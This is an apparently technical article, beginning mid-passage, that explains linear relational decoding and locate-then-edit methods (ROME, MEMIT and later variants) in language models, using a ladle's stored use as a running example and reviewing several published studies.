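| Rows of the Jacobian $J$ | (3, −1) and (−1, 1) | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) |
| $Js$ | (6, −2) | (−4, 4) |
| $F(s) - Js$ | (3, 1) | (5, −1) |

Averaging the two Jacobians and the two vectors in the last row gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

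A ladle has the state (3, 1). With $\beta = 1$, the map gives (5, −2) + (4, 0) = (9, −2), so "serving" scores much higher than "cutting". Scissors have the state (1, 3), and the map gives (−1, 2) + (4, 0) = (3, 2). "Serving" is wrong here, but it still scores higher because the constant $b$ adds 4 to its score. With $\beta = 2.25$, the result for scissors becomes (−2.25, 4.5) + (4, 0) = (1.75, 4.5), and "cutting" scores higher. Increasing $\beta$ gives the part that depends on the subject more weight relative to the constant.

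### Faithfulness and causality

The main test of the map is faithfulness, which is how often its top word matches the model's own top word for subjects outside the eight examples. In the invented case, the map with $\beta = 2.25$ matches the model on both the ladle and the scissors, while the map with $\beta = 1$ matches only on the ladle. Faithfulness measures agreement with the model, not whether the answer is true. Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts the model got right and compared only the first token of each answer.

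A map could score well on this test by reading information that the model never uses. To check for this, the researchers ran the map backwards. They calculated how the subject's state would have to change for the model to give a different answer:

$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

Here $o$ is the final state for the original subject and $o'$ is the final state for another subject with the desired answer. To change the ladle's answer to "cutting", the researcher uses the ladle's $o$ = (9, −2) and the knife's $o'$ = (1, 3). The difference $o' - o$ is (−8, 5), and multiplying it by the inverse of $W$ gives $\Delta s$ = (−3, 2). Adding this to the ladle's state moves it from (3, 1) to (0, 3), close to the knife's (0, 4). The researcher inserts the new state at "ladle" and runs the rest of the real model. The test succeeds if the model's top word is now "cutting". The map's causality score is the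 share of tests that succeed.

An exact inverse does not work well with thousands of dimensions. If $W$ shrinks some direction to a hundredth of its length, the inverse stretches that direction a hundredfold, along with any noise in it. Hernandez and colleagues therefore inverted only the directions that $W$ scales up the most, and chose how many to keep for each relation.

Even if the edit succeeds in changing the use, moving the ladle's state towards the knife's could also change the model's answers about the ladle's shape. Asking the edited model whether a ladle has a deep bowl would help to check for this.

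### Results for 47 relations

Of the dataset's 47 relations, 26 are encyclopedic, eight are commonsense, six are linguistic and seven concern biases, such as the gender people associate with a job. For each relation, Hernandez and colleagues averaged the results of 24 runs with different random examples. For 48% of the relations, they found a map that reproduced GPT-J's answers for most subjects. The scores ranged from 0.98 for comparative adjectives to 0.06 for companies' chief executives, and countries' capitals scored 0.88.

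Three simpler methods captured less of the model's behaviour: adding one constant vector to every subject's state, fitting an ordinary regression to eight examples, and applying the original method to the subject's embedding, before the early layers had added information to it. If a ladle's use is already in the word's embedding, a map from there should do nearly as well as one from a middle layer. But for two of the 47 relations, including the gender of names, the embedding was the best place for the causal edit.

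The test can also miss a usable map if it uses the wrong layer. For the sport an athlete plays, faithfulness was high between layers 7 and 17 and then fell sharply. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that later layers stop representing facts about the subject and mainly predict the next word. When they removed the words between the athlete's name and the answer, the drop disappeared. In "A ladle is used for", the word after "ladle" is "is", so a map fitted at too late a layer could fail even if an earlier layer represented the use.

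A fitted map can also recover a fact that the model does not output. In one experiment, each prompt contained a false statement twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, followed by the start of the same sentence for GPT-J to complete. The model ranked the right answer first for only 2% of 11,891 prompts. Applying the relation's map to the subject's state ranked the right answer first for 54%. The same approach could test whether the state at "ladle" still encodes that ladles are for serving when the prompt repeats the false claim that they are for sweeping.

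### The relation from tasks to tools

One of the eight commonsense relations, "task done by tool", is closely related to what objects are used for. Hernandez and colleagues name it, along with company chief executives, as a relation that the linear map approximates poorly in GPT-J. The map's faithfulness on this relation was 0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across the 24 runs.

Its subjects are tasks and its answers are 51 different tools, which is the reverse of "used for". For the ladle, the map would take the hidden state at "soup" as input. Inverting the matrix would not produce a map for "used for", because the inverse goes from a final state that predicts "ladle" back to an earlier state at "soup", whereas a map for "used for" has to start from the state at "ladle".

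The score is also imprecise. The dataset has only 52 pairs, and GPT-J correctly answered about 31 of the 44 left after eight were used as examples. If a map matched the model on half of 31 facts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 33% to 67%. For a score of 29%, it would run from about 16% to 47%. Averaging over 24 runs makes the score depend less on which examples were chosen, but it does not make the list more representative, because every run draws on the same 52 tasks. Even 47% is well below the 0.88 for capitals. The lower end, 16%, is well above what always naming the same tool would achieve, which is about 4% at most because the 52 tasks have 51 different tools.

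Tools and chief executives differ much more in the causal test, where changing the subject's state produced the desired tool 76% of the time but the desired chief executive only 31% of the time. For tools, causality exceeds faithfulness by 0.47, the widest gap among the 46 relations with individual scores. So the map for tools is useful for changing the model's answer even though it usually fails to predict that answer by itself. After a causal edit, the model's own layers complete the computation, and they can compensate for a state that is only approximately right.

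The choice of settings may also explain some of the gap. Hernandez and colleagues picked the layer and the number of directions that gave the best causality score for each relation, which favors causality. For tools they used layer 5, and faithfulness might have been higher at another layer.

### Other commonsense relations

The scores for GPT-J vary widely among the eight commonsense relations:

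| Relation | Different answers | Facts GPT-J got right (average) | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substance to phase of matter | 3 | 30.4 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Thing to category | 10 | 52.7 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Fruit to outside colour | 9 | 11.7 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Fruit to inside colour | 6 | 10.2 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Word to sentiment | 3 | 47.2 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Occupation to workplace | 24 | 18.2 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
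| Task to type of person | 32 | 18.0 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Task to tool | 51 | 30.6 | 0.29 | 0.76 |

Commonsense knowledge is therefore not generally hard to read with a linear map. The map for categories is the most relevant to the ladle. If a linear map can recover the fact that a ladle is a utensil, one may also recover uses that follow from that category. A map for "used for" could then score well by answering "cooking" for every utensil, provided the model's own answers were equally general. Testing it on ladles, whisks and graters, which belong to one category but have different uses, would show whether it also recovers the use specific to each object.

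The three relations with the most answers have the three lowest scores. This pattern supports only tentative conclusions, because several samples are very small and the relations also differ in subject type.

### Relations or coarse properties

A high score on one relation does not show that the map is specific to that relation. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) applied the map for each relation to the subjects of every other relation. A map that captured one specific relation should fail on the others, but some maps worked almost as well on other relations. The maps for the gender associated with occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics were nearly interchangeable, scoring around 0.65 on one another's subjects. The maps for the inside and outside colours of fruit were also interchangeable,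 but scored only about 0.3. These scores compare the map's answer with the true answer, so they are not on the same scale as the faithfulness scores from 2023.

Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly extract coarse properties, such as a gender, a colour or a country. The same pattern appeared in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX. The coarseness of these properties also helps explain why they could compress the maps so heavily. The 47 separate matrices contain about 788 million numbers, but a shared structure with fewer than one million gave more accurate answers than the original averaging method. When they used such a structure to generate maps for new relations, it succeeded only for relations very close to those it was trained on.

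Some overlaps had little to do with meaning. The map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because "smallest" starts with the same token as "small". The maps for relations about age had almost nothing in common, even though those relations share meaning.

In their larger dataset of 79 relations, Christ and colleagues grouped relations by properties such as colour, gender and country. They put both task relations under a general "commonsense" heading instead. This reflects how they organised the data and is not evidence that the map for tools captures something unique.

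A "used for" map that recovers the use of a ladle might be extracting any activity associated with its subject. To test this, a researcher could apply the map to occupations. If it gives "cooking" for a chef and "cutting" for a barber, it would not be specific to the purposes of tools.

The constant part of the map can also account for much of its accuracy. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, compared the full map with a version that kept only the matrix $W$, as in Paccanaro and Hinton's original proposal. For 14 relations between word forms in GPT-J, the full map scored 95% and the matrix alone 90%. For other relations, including encyclopedic and word-meaning relations, the full map scored 61% and the matrix alone 40%. The gap was even larger for the colours of things in Llama-7B, where the full map scored 70% and the matrix alone 19%,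 while adding the constant to the subject's state without the matrix scored 45%. If uses resemble colours in this respect, much of a map's success could come from pushing every subject towards typical uses.

### Predicting the score without the relation

If maps mostly extract properties already available in a subject's state, we should be able to predict their success without knowing the relation. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, using a method they call the entity lens. They gave the model a neutral prompt, such as "France is known for", and averaged Jacobians over other subjects of the same type. Applying the average to the state at "France" ranks the whole vocabulary by how readily the model would say each token about France. The researchers then checked where the model's answers to specific questions,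 such as what the capital is, ranked.

The typical answer ranked about third for the countries of cities and around 32,000th for the chief executives of companies. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, ranking the relations by this measure gave a similar order to ranking them by faithfulness, with a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean identical orders. Rohweder and colleagues favour salience as the explanation, meaning that a linear map recovers an answer to the extent that the model readily associates it with the subject, whatever the question.

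They also measured salience by letting the model write freely about each subject. The text included the correct country for 96% of cities, but the correct father for only 11% of people. Across 14 relations, this measure correlated at 0.57 with how often the lens ranked the right answer in its top five.

The support from other models is weaker. The correlation between the lens and faithfulness ranged from 0.43 to 0.69 in six other models, and was lowest in GPT-J, the source of the tool result. In GPT-J and Qwen3 8B, reading the subject's state directly through the model's output layer predicted faithfulness better than the lens did. That simpler method also ignores the relation, so its success fits the general claim but weakens the case for this lens. The correlation also depended on the exact form of the neutral prompt. In Qwen3 8B, adding a blank line before the prompt raised the correlation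 from 0.34 to 0.66.

Rohweder and colleagues split each map into a constant part and a part that depends on the subject, then combined the constant for capitals with the subject part for largest cities. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, the mixed map gave the right capital 12 times, as often as the original map for capitals, while the constant alone never did. So the constant seems to indicate the kind of answer, while the other part supplies information about the subject that several relations can share. The constant for "used for" might similarly indicate that the answer is an activity, with the state at "ladle" supplying information about serving, soup and kitchens.

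None of the 28 relations is commonsense. Rohweder and colleagues required named entities as subjects and excluded tasks because "is known for" does not suit them. The following prediction about uses is therefore an inference. Much of the meaning of "ladle" is what a ladle does, so its use should come to mind readily, and a map from things to uses should be quite faithful. But serving soup may bring to mind bowls, restaurants and spoons before ladles. The salience account therefore predicts a higher score for "used for" than for "task done by tool", even with the same model and pairs.

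Salience also predicts differences between objects such as scissors, which bring cutting to mind at once, and a brick, which has no single prominent use. But Rohweder and colleagues had little success predicting which individual facts a map would recover, with a typical correlation of 0.24 within relations. The average for a set of tools would therefore be a safer test of salience than comparing scissors with bricks.

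### Why the map for tools scores low

Several explanations could account for the score of 0.29, and they are not equally plausible for this relation.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a relation with hundreds of possible answers may be too broad for a model to encode linearly in one layer. The commonsense scores fit this, but the number of answers cannot be the whole explanation. Adjective comparatives have 57 different answers, more than the tool relation, and a score of 0.98. Each comparative is a form of the subject itself, which makes the task much easier. In the study by Rohweder and colleagues, the number of subjects that share an answer was by itself only weakly related to faithfulness (0.36), but it mattered more at the extremes. A map could guess a name's gender from two options even when gender was not salient, but it did badly on parents and chief executives, who are different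 for almost every subject. The tool relation is near the second extreme because almost every task has its own tool.

"Used for" should be easier in this respect, since many tools share a use such as cutting, but part of any improvement would come from these repeated answers. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) warns that faithfulness can be high because the model and the map both give the same default answer. Across 28 relations in four models, its fitted maps beat the most common answer by 33 to 37 percentage points, so repetition did not fully explain their performance.

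Another possibility is that the model rarely saw the subject and answer together. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found that linear representations of encyclopedic facts were strongly related, throughout training, to how often the subject and answer occurred together in the training text. Rohweder and colleagues found a more moderate correlation of 0.46 in OLMo-3-7B, and a slightly higher one, 0.57, with the frequency of the answer alone. Tools such as ladles are mentioned less often than countries, so frequency may well matter here, but nobody has reported counts for the 52 pairs. OLMo's training data is public, so researchers could count how many documents contain both "ladle" and "serving".

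Merullo and colleagues also found that linear representations are stronger for relations on which the model is more accurate when given examples. That does little to explain the low score for tools, because GPT-J was right about the tasks of tools about 70% of the time, compared with about 72% for the phases of substances, where the map scored 0.87.

First-token scoring is not a good explanation either, since the 51 tools have 50 different first tokens in GPT-J. Having more than one right answer is more likely to matter. The map gets no credit for "spoon" if the model's answer is "ladle", and when two answers are nearly tied, a small error in the map can reverse their order.

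The most plausible explanation is that there are many different answers, that these have close alternatives, and perhaps that the tool is not very salient given the task. This also fits the high causality score, because a map can be too imprecise to choose between a ladle and a spoon but still good enough to change the model's answer from either one to a very different tool. Testing several hundred tasks and counting every acceptable tool as correct would show how much of the gap comes from close alternatives.

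### Linear information the map can miss

A low score also doesn't rule out a linear encoding of the answer in the subject's state. The averaged Jacobian is only one way to look for a linear map, and it uses just eight examples.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, instead trained a linear map to predict the answer's vector in the model's output layer. They found linear information about answers in the subject states of all five models they tested, though this is not evidence that the models use it. The information was considerably weaker in the input embeddings than in the middle and later layers. On encyclopedic relations from T-REx, the map for the best layer gave the right answer 53–55% of the time in three of these models, compared with 14–18% for always choosing the most common answer.

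Training also needs more data than the current list of tools provides. With 4,096 numbers per hidden state and about 50 facts, a probe could fit the training pairs perfectly and still fail on new tools. A study of uses would need many more objects and should exclude some categories from training entirely.

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, trained a probe to match the model's probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of only its top word. This suits things with several uses. Suppose the set contains three uses of a ladle, and the model gives "serving" 0.40, "scooping" 0.33 and "ladling" 0.27. If the probe swaps the first two numbers, its top word is wrong and its faithfulness for this fact is zero. The probabilities are still almost identical, which the Kullback–Leibler divergence captures:

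$$D = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Here $p$ comes from the model and $q$ from the probe. For the ladle, $D$ is about 0.01, where 0 is a perfect match. The set of uses must also include wrong ones, such as "cutting" and "sweeping", or the probe could never make a serious mistake.

Valer and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 2B on the language, tense, subjectivity and truth of whole sentences. Their new probe found strong linear structure for tense and truth in both models. The older averaged-Jacobian method came close only for truth. The comparison slightly favours the probe, because the older method needed a different prompt, which in two cases made the language model strongly prefer particular answers. The probe also learned from thousands of sentences.

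The results depended on the model and, to some extent, on the phrasing. For the language of a sentence, the probe's score for matching the model's answers was 0.98 in Llama and 0.62 in Gemma. For questions about truth, changing the answer options from "True" and "False" to "Yes" and "No" or "Valid" and "Invalid" made little difference in Llama but shifted the scores substantially in Gemma, especially in the early layers. Hernandez and colleagues had found only small changes when they reworded four relations for GPT-J, with faithfulness for a person's occupation, for example, staying between 0.41 and 0.46. A study of the ladle should therefore fit separate maps for "A ladle is used for" and "People use a ladle for", in more than one model, before treating a high or low score as a property of the relation.

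## Changing a stored use by editing weights

A locate-then-edit method can make a model complete "A ladle is used for" with "digging soil" by rewriting MLP weights at a chosen layer and token position, without retraining the model. Most of these methods build on two editors from 2022. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) writes one fact into one layer, and MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) writes many facts into several layers at once. Both were designed for encyclopedic facts.

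### Writing one use into one layer

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* introduced causal tracing and ROME. ROME edits the second matrix of an MLP layer, $W$. The key $k$ is now the whole vector of activations inside the layer, and the value $Wk$ is what the layer adds to the hidden state. The edit has three steps.

The first step is to compute a key, $k_*$, for the subject. The researcher puts "ladle" after 50 short random texts, records the activations at "ladle" each time, and averages them.

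The second is to find a value that produces the new answer. Gradient descent searches for a vector that makes the model say "digging" when it replaces the layer's output at "ladle":

$$v_* = \arg\min_z \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o_* \mid x_j, p) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

Here $z$ is the candidate vector, $P_z$ is the model's probability distribution with $z$ in place, and $P$ is its ordinary distribution. The new answer is $o_*$, the prompt "A ladle is used for" is $p$, and the $x_j$ are $N$ random texts placed before it. The last term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises changes in the model's predictions after the prompt $p'$, "A ladle is a", so that the model still treats a ladle as the same kind of thing.

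This penalty suits an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, where it would still be a tower, but it works less well for changing a ladle's use, because what a ladle is and what it is for are hard to separate. If the model continues "A ladle is a" with "kitchen utensil", preserving that prediction works against turning the ladle into a garden tool. A weak edit could therefore result from the penalty rather than from how the model stores uses.

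The third step writes the pair into the matrix:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

$\hat{W}$ is the edited matrix. $C$ equals $KK^\top$, where the columns of $K$ are keys from ordinary text, and the researchers estimated it from Wikipedia. $\Lambda$ is the gap between the wanted and current output, divided by a scaling factor. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the layer's output moves by a share of the same gap:

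$$\text{share}(k) = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

To see what $C$ does, suppose each key has two numbers. The first is high for kitchen utensils, which are common in the text, and the second is high for things with a deep bowl, which are rarer. Let $C$ be a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1.

| Thing | Key | Share of the edit without $C$ | Share with $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
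| Ladle | (1, 1) | 100% | 100% |
| Scoop | (1, 0.8) | 90% | 84% |
| Whisk | (1, 0) | 50% | 20% |

Dividing by $C$ shifts the edit towards directions that few other keys share, so the whisk's stored use stays mostly unchanged. It does little to protect the scoop's stored use, because the scoop's key is almost the same as the ladle's. If the keys of real household objects overlap like this, edits to their uses will spread to similar objects even when the model stores each use separately.

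On 10,000 encyclopedic facts from the question-answering dataset zsRE, ROME made the new answer GPT-2 XL's top prediction 99.8% of the time, and 88.1% of the time when the question was reworded. Accuracy on unrelated facts stayed at 24.2%. The researchers warn that this figure is not a sensitive measure of damage, because the unrelated facts covered a very wide range of subjects and an edit is more likely to harm closely related ones. A test that edits what ladles are used for should therefore also check similar objects, such as scoops and dippers.

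### Spreading the edit over several layers

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, replaced ROME's exact constraint with a compromise. MEMIT looks for the matrix with the smallest total squared error over the old key-value pairs and the new ones. The solution adds the following change to the original matrix $W_0$:

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top \left(C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top\right)^{-1} \qquad R = M_1 - W_0 K_1 \qquad C_0 = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[kk^\top]$$

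The columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of $M_1$ are the values those keys should produce. $R$ is the difference between these values and the current output. $\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]$ is an average over keys from ordinary text, and $\lambda$, typically 15,000, sets how strongly the method protects old associations.

Because of the compromise, a layer makes only part of the requested change. For a single fact, the fraction is $a/(1+a)$, where $a = k_*^\top C_0^{-1} k_*$. With the invented ladle key, and the earlier $C$ as $C_0$, $a$ is 1.25, so the layer makes about 56% of the change.

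MEMIT makes up for this by editing a range of layers. It first finds the change that the hidden state at "ladle" needs after the last layer of the range, $L$, for the model to answer "digging". Then it works upwards, giving each layer $l$ a share:

$$r^l = \frac{z - h^L}{L - l + 1}$$

In this formula, $h^L$ is the current hidden state at "ladle" after layer $L$, $z$ is now the target hidden state there, and $r^l$ is what layer $l$ should add. For GPT-J, the range is layers 3 to 8. Layer 3 should add a sixth of the gap between $h^L$ and $z$, layer 4 a fifth of what is left, and so on until layer 8 adds the whole remainder. As *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* explains, changing one layer shifts the activations in all later ones, so the method recomputes the keys and the remaining gap after every layer.

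After 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J, MEMIT produced the new answer 96.7% of the time, and accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row produced the new answer only 21.0% of the time and cut accuracy on unrelated facts to 0.9%. MEMIT is still a standard reference. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses it to represent locate-then-edit methods, and *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) analyses how its updates behave across languages.

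### Replacing a use or adding one

An object can have several uses, so a researcher who adds digging soil as a use for a ladle has to decide whether it should replace serving soup or be stored alongside it. Editing a landmark's location doesn't require this decision, because if the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it is no longer in Paris.

The standard method assumes that a new use replaces the old one. Meng and colleagues rule out edit requests that give one subject and relation two different answers, so "digging soil" and "serving soup" could not both be targets for the ladle. Even a single request lowers the probability of the other uses, because training pushes the probability of "digging" towards 1 and the probabilities must add up to 1. The table starts from the invented probabilities used earlier and compares an ordinary edit with one that adds a use.

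| Next word | Before | Ordinary edit | Added use |
|---|---|---|---|
| digging | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| serving | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| scooping | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| ladling | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| all other words | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.28 |

One way to add a use would be to replace the first term of ROME's objective with $-\sum_a q(a)\log P_z(a \mid p)$, where $q$ is the distribution in the last column, so that the search fits the whole distribution.

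A simpler option is to stop the search early. Gupta and colleagues tried this for true/false judgements, stopping once the right verdict reached a set probability. In GPT-2 Large on PEP3k, stopping at 0.925 gave an F1 score of 93.1%, slightly better than not stopping (91.8%), but stopping at 0.7 gave only 83.0%. The score probably fell at 0.7 because the edited weights produce only part of the intended change, so a modest target is too weak to alter the verdict. An edit with a target probability of 0.30 for "digging" could fall short in the same way.

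Deleting a use is difficult because lowering the probability of "serving" may just raise that of "ladling", which names the same use. The edit has to lower the total probability of all the use's wordings. "Scooping" is ambiguous because people scoop both soup and soil, so the test also has to include the word that follows.

### Choosing the token and the layers

ROME and MEMIT edit at the last token of the subject. Gupta and colleagues doubted that this was the best place to edit commonsense knowledge, because the plausibility of a commonsense statement depends on every part of it. Their version of MEMIT, called MEMIT_CSK, can edit at the subject, the verb or the final noun.

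MEMIT_CSK also chooses layers differently. MEMIT edits the layer with the largest causal effect and the four below it. Gupta and colleagues give a made-up example in which the effect peaks at layer 5 but remains high afterwards. MEMIT would edit layers 1 to 5, whose average effect is 0.22, although layers 4 to 8 average 0.38. MEMIT_CSK tries both the window ending at the peak and the window with the highest average. For GPT-2 XL on 20Q, the best edit on the validation data was still at the subject, but in layers 2 to 6 instead of 1 to 3. This change of layers made only a small difference, raising F1 from 90.3% to 92.3%.

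The researchers chose these settings on a small validation set and then applied them to a separate edit set, with 1,531 statements for PEP3k and 2,548 for 20Q. Efficacy is the share of wrong verdicts that the method corrects, and relapse is the share of right verdicts that it spoils. The model is GPT-2 XL, already fine-tuned on the true/false task, and all scores are percentages:

| Method | PEP3k F1 | PEP3k efficacy | PEP3k relapse | 20Q F1 | 20Q efficacy | 20Q relapse |
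|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 76.47 | 0 | 0 | 75.77 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit at subject | 84.72 | 77.22 | 12.98 | 86.46 | 65.73 | 6.90 |
| Edit at verb | 91.90 | 88.33 | 7.00 | 79.03 | 35.91 | 7.11 |
| Edit at final noun | 86.69 | 72.78 | 8.97 | 88.09 | 76.60 | 8.21 |
| Fine-tuning, early stopping | 80.93 | 50.83 | 9.82 | 77.36 | 30.97 | 7.80 |
| Fine-tuning, fixed length | 56.89 | 98.89 | 55.25 | 48.02 | 88.63 | 64.96 |

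Based on the percentages for PEP3k, the model started with about 360 wrong verdicts. Editing at the verb corrected about 318 of them but made about 82 of the 1,171 correct verdicts wrong.

Editing at the verb token works best on PEP3k but worst on 20Q. The validation data did not always identify the best token. On 20Q, the subject did best in validation but scored 86.46% on the edit set, while the final noun scored 88.09%.

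Fine-tuning for a fixed number of passes corrected nearly every mistake on PEP3k but made more than half of the correct verdicts wrong. Early stopping reduced the damage but left about half of the mistakes uncorrected. This early-stopping baseline had an advantage, because the researchers picked its best checkpoint using the edit set. But they fine-tuned the model to repair its mistakes, while MEMIT's formula explicitly protects old associations. Mixing correctly judged statements into the fine-tuning data would make the comparison fairer. Editing's advantage also depends on which token is edited. In GPT-2 Large on PEP3k, edits at the subject (79.36%) and final noun (77.65%) both scored below fine-tuning with early stopping (80.92%).

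These edits change a verdict rather than the recall of a use, and their positions only partly apply to the prompt "A ladle is used for". The final noun is part of the missing answer in that prompt, so the main places to edit are "ladle", "used" and "for". The model has not yet processed the relation at "ladle". By "for" it has processed both the object and the relation, but the hidden state there may resemble the one at "for" in "A broom is used for".

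### Editing longer answers

*Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* addresses the editing of facts whose answers are whole phrases. Its Dynamics-aware Editing Method, or DEM, chooses which layers to edit separately for each fact. For each MLP and attention layer, it computes the cosine similarity between the last token's hidden states before and after the layer. It then edits the three layers where the similarity is closest to zero, on the assumption that they contribute most. The weight update follows MEMIT, but DEM applies it to attention as well as MLP weights.

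GPT-4 scored how closely the edited models' text matched the target. The "commonsense" column shows how well an edit about "PersonX" carried over to named people such as James or David:

| Editor | GPT-J efficacy | GPT-J commonsense | LLaMA-2 7B efficacy | LLaMA-2 7B commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 7.2 | 18.7 | 9.2 |
| MEMIT | 45.6 | 21.8 | 42.9 | 23.8 |
| PMET | 56.8 | 27.9 | 58.7 | 27.7 |
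| DEM | 60.3 | 41.7 | 62.2 | 43.4 |

PMET refines MEMIT by taking attention into account when it computes the new values. DEM's efficacy of about 60 is far below the near-perfect scores for encyclopedic facts, but the commonsense answers are longer and scored differently, so the gap does not show that common sense is harder to edit.

In GPT-J, turning off DEM's attention edits lowered efficacy only from 60.3 to 58.5, while turning off its MLP edits lowered it to 18.8, close to the unedited model. Editing attention layers therefore contributed very little, even though the same paper had concluded from tracing that commonsense knowledge is widely dispersed over them. Choosing layers separately for each fact mattered more, especially for the commonsense score, which fell to 31.5 without it.

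The specificity score is hard to trust. DEM scored 50.3 and the unedited GPT-J scored 9.4, even though an unedited model cannot have been damaged by editing. The score seems to depend more on whether a model gives particular answers to related prompts than on whether editing left its answers unchanged.

The results also say little about uses, which account for only 311 of roughly 96,000 entries in the paper's count of its source data.

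### Whether a successful edit shows where a fact is stored

If rewriting layer 6 makes a model say that ladles dig soil, one might infer that layer 6 held the old use. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this inference on 652 encyclopedic facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, the researchers traced how much of the answer's probability each layer restored, edited the fact at different layers with ROME, and checked whether the edits worked better at layers where the traced effect was larger.

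The correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

This result arises partly because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But the finding also held when the researchers repeated the test with MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and with other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

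Their explanation is that a model builds up information over many layers, so a strong edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Many layers could store a given fact, but only some do. An edit at layer 6 therefore shows that layer 6 can make the model say "digging soil", but not that layer 6 supplied "serving soup" before the edit.

The MEMIT_CSK results fit this reading. On PEP3k, edits to layers 1 to 5 at the subject, layers 6 to 8 at the verb and layers 3 to 5 at the final noun each corrected more than 70% of the mistakes. The same judgements are unlikely to have their main store in all three places.

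Tracing did help identify the last subject token as a good place, on average, to edit encyclopedic facts. The researchers caution that other forms of knowledge may behave differently, and nobody has repeated the experiment on uses. A repeat would be worth doing with a method whose success varies more between layers than ROME's. If a ladle's use is already present in the first layer or two, tracing results might match editing success more closely than they do for named entities.

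### Edits that also change a ladle's material or location

An edit at "ladle" takes effect before the model has read which property of the ladle the sentence is about. The edited layer therefore adds much the same new value in "A ladle is used for", "A ladle is made of" and "A ladle is kept in the". *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) showed that this causes errors in encyclopedic facts. After ROME changed Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese in GPT-2 XL, the model's output also gave his club as Shanghai Shenhua instead of FC Barcelona.

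To measure the problem, they asked about other relations of the edited subject and checked whether the original answer was still more probable than the edit's new answer. They also built an alternative editor, RETS, which edits at the last token of the relation, in a middle-to-late layer. By then the model has read both the subject and the relation. To protect other subjects, RETS adds keys from prompts about them to the matrix $C$. The scores are percentages:

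| Model and editor | New answer | Reworded prompt | Same relation, other subjects | Same subject, other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS | 100.0 | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.0 | 79.4 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J, RETS | 100.0 | 74.2 | 65.5 | 83.3 |
| Llama-2 7B, ROME | 99.9 | 93.4 | 77.4 | 53.6 |
| Llama-2 7B, RETS | 98.3 | 74.6 | 72.3 | 83.1 |

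RETS protects the subject's other facts much better, but its edits work less well when the prompt is reworded and disturb other subjects more. Without the added keys, the score for other subjects in GPT-2 XL fell to 35.1%. Editing at "ladle" could therefore change the ladle's stored material and location, and editing at "for" could change the stored uses of whisks and brooms.

The measure would need changing for household objects. After "A ladle is made of", the word "digging" is unlikely under almost any edit, so "metal" would still be more probable than "digging" even if the model's most likely answer had become "soil" or "wood". Comparing the model's full set of predictions before and after the edit would reveal that change.

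Material is also a better test than location. A ladle used to dig soil can still be metal, so a change in the model's answer about material is probably an error. But people who dug with ladles might well keep them in a shed, so a model that changes the location from kitchen to shed could be over-generalizing or drawing a sensible conclusion. Messi's case is clearer, because speaking Chinese does not mean a footballer plays for a Shanghai team.

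### Newer editors and stricter tests

*AlphaEdit* (2024) limits side effects by restricting the update to the null space of the keys to be preserved. This space contains the directions perpendicular to all of those keys, so the layer's output for them doesn't change. In the earlier two-number example, preserving the whisk's key (1, 0) would make the edit depend only on the second number. The ladle would still receive the full change and the whisk none, but a scoop whose key was not preserved would receive 80% of the change.

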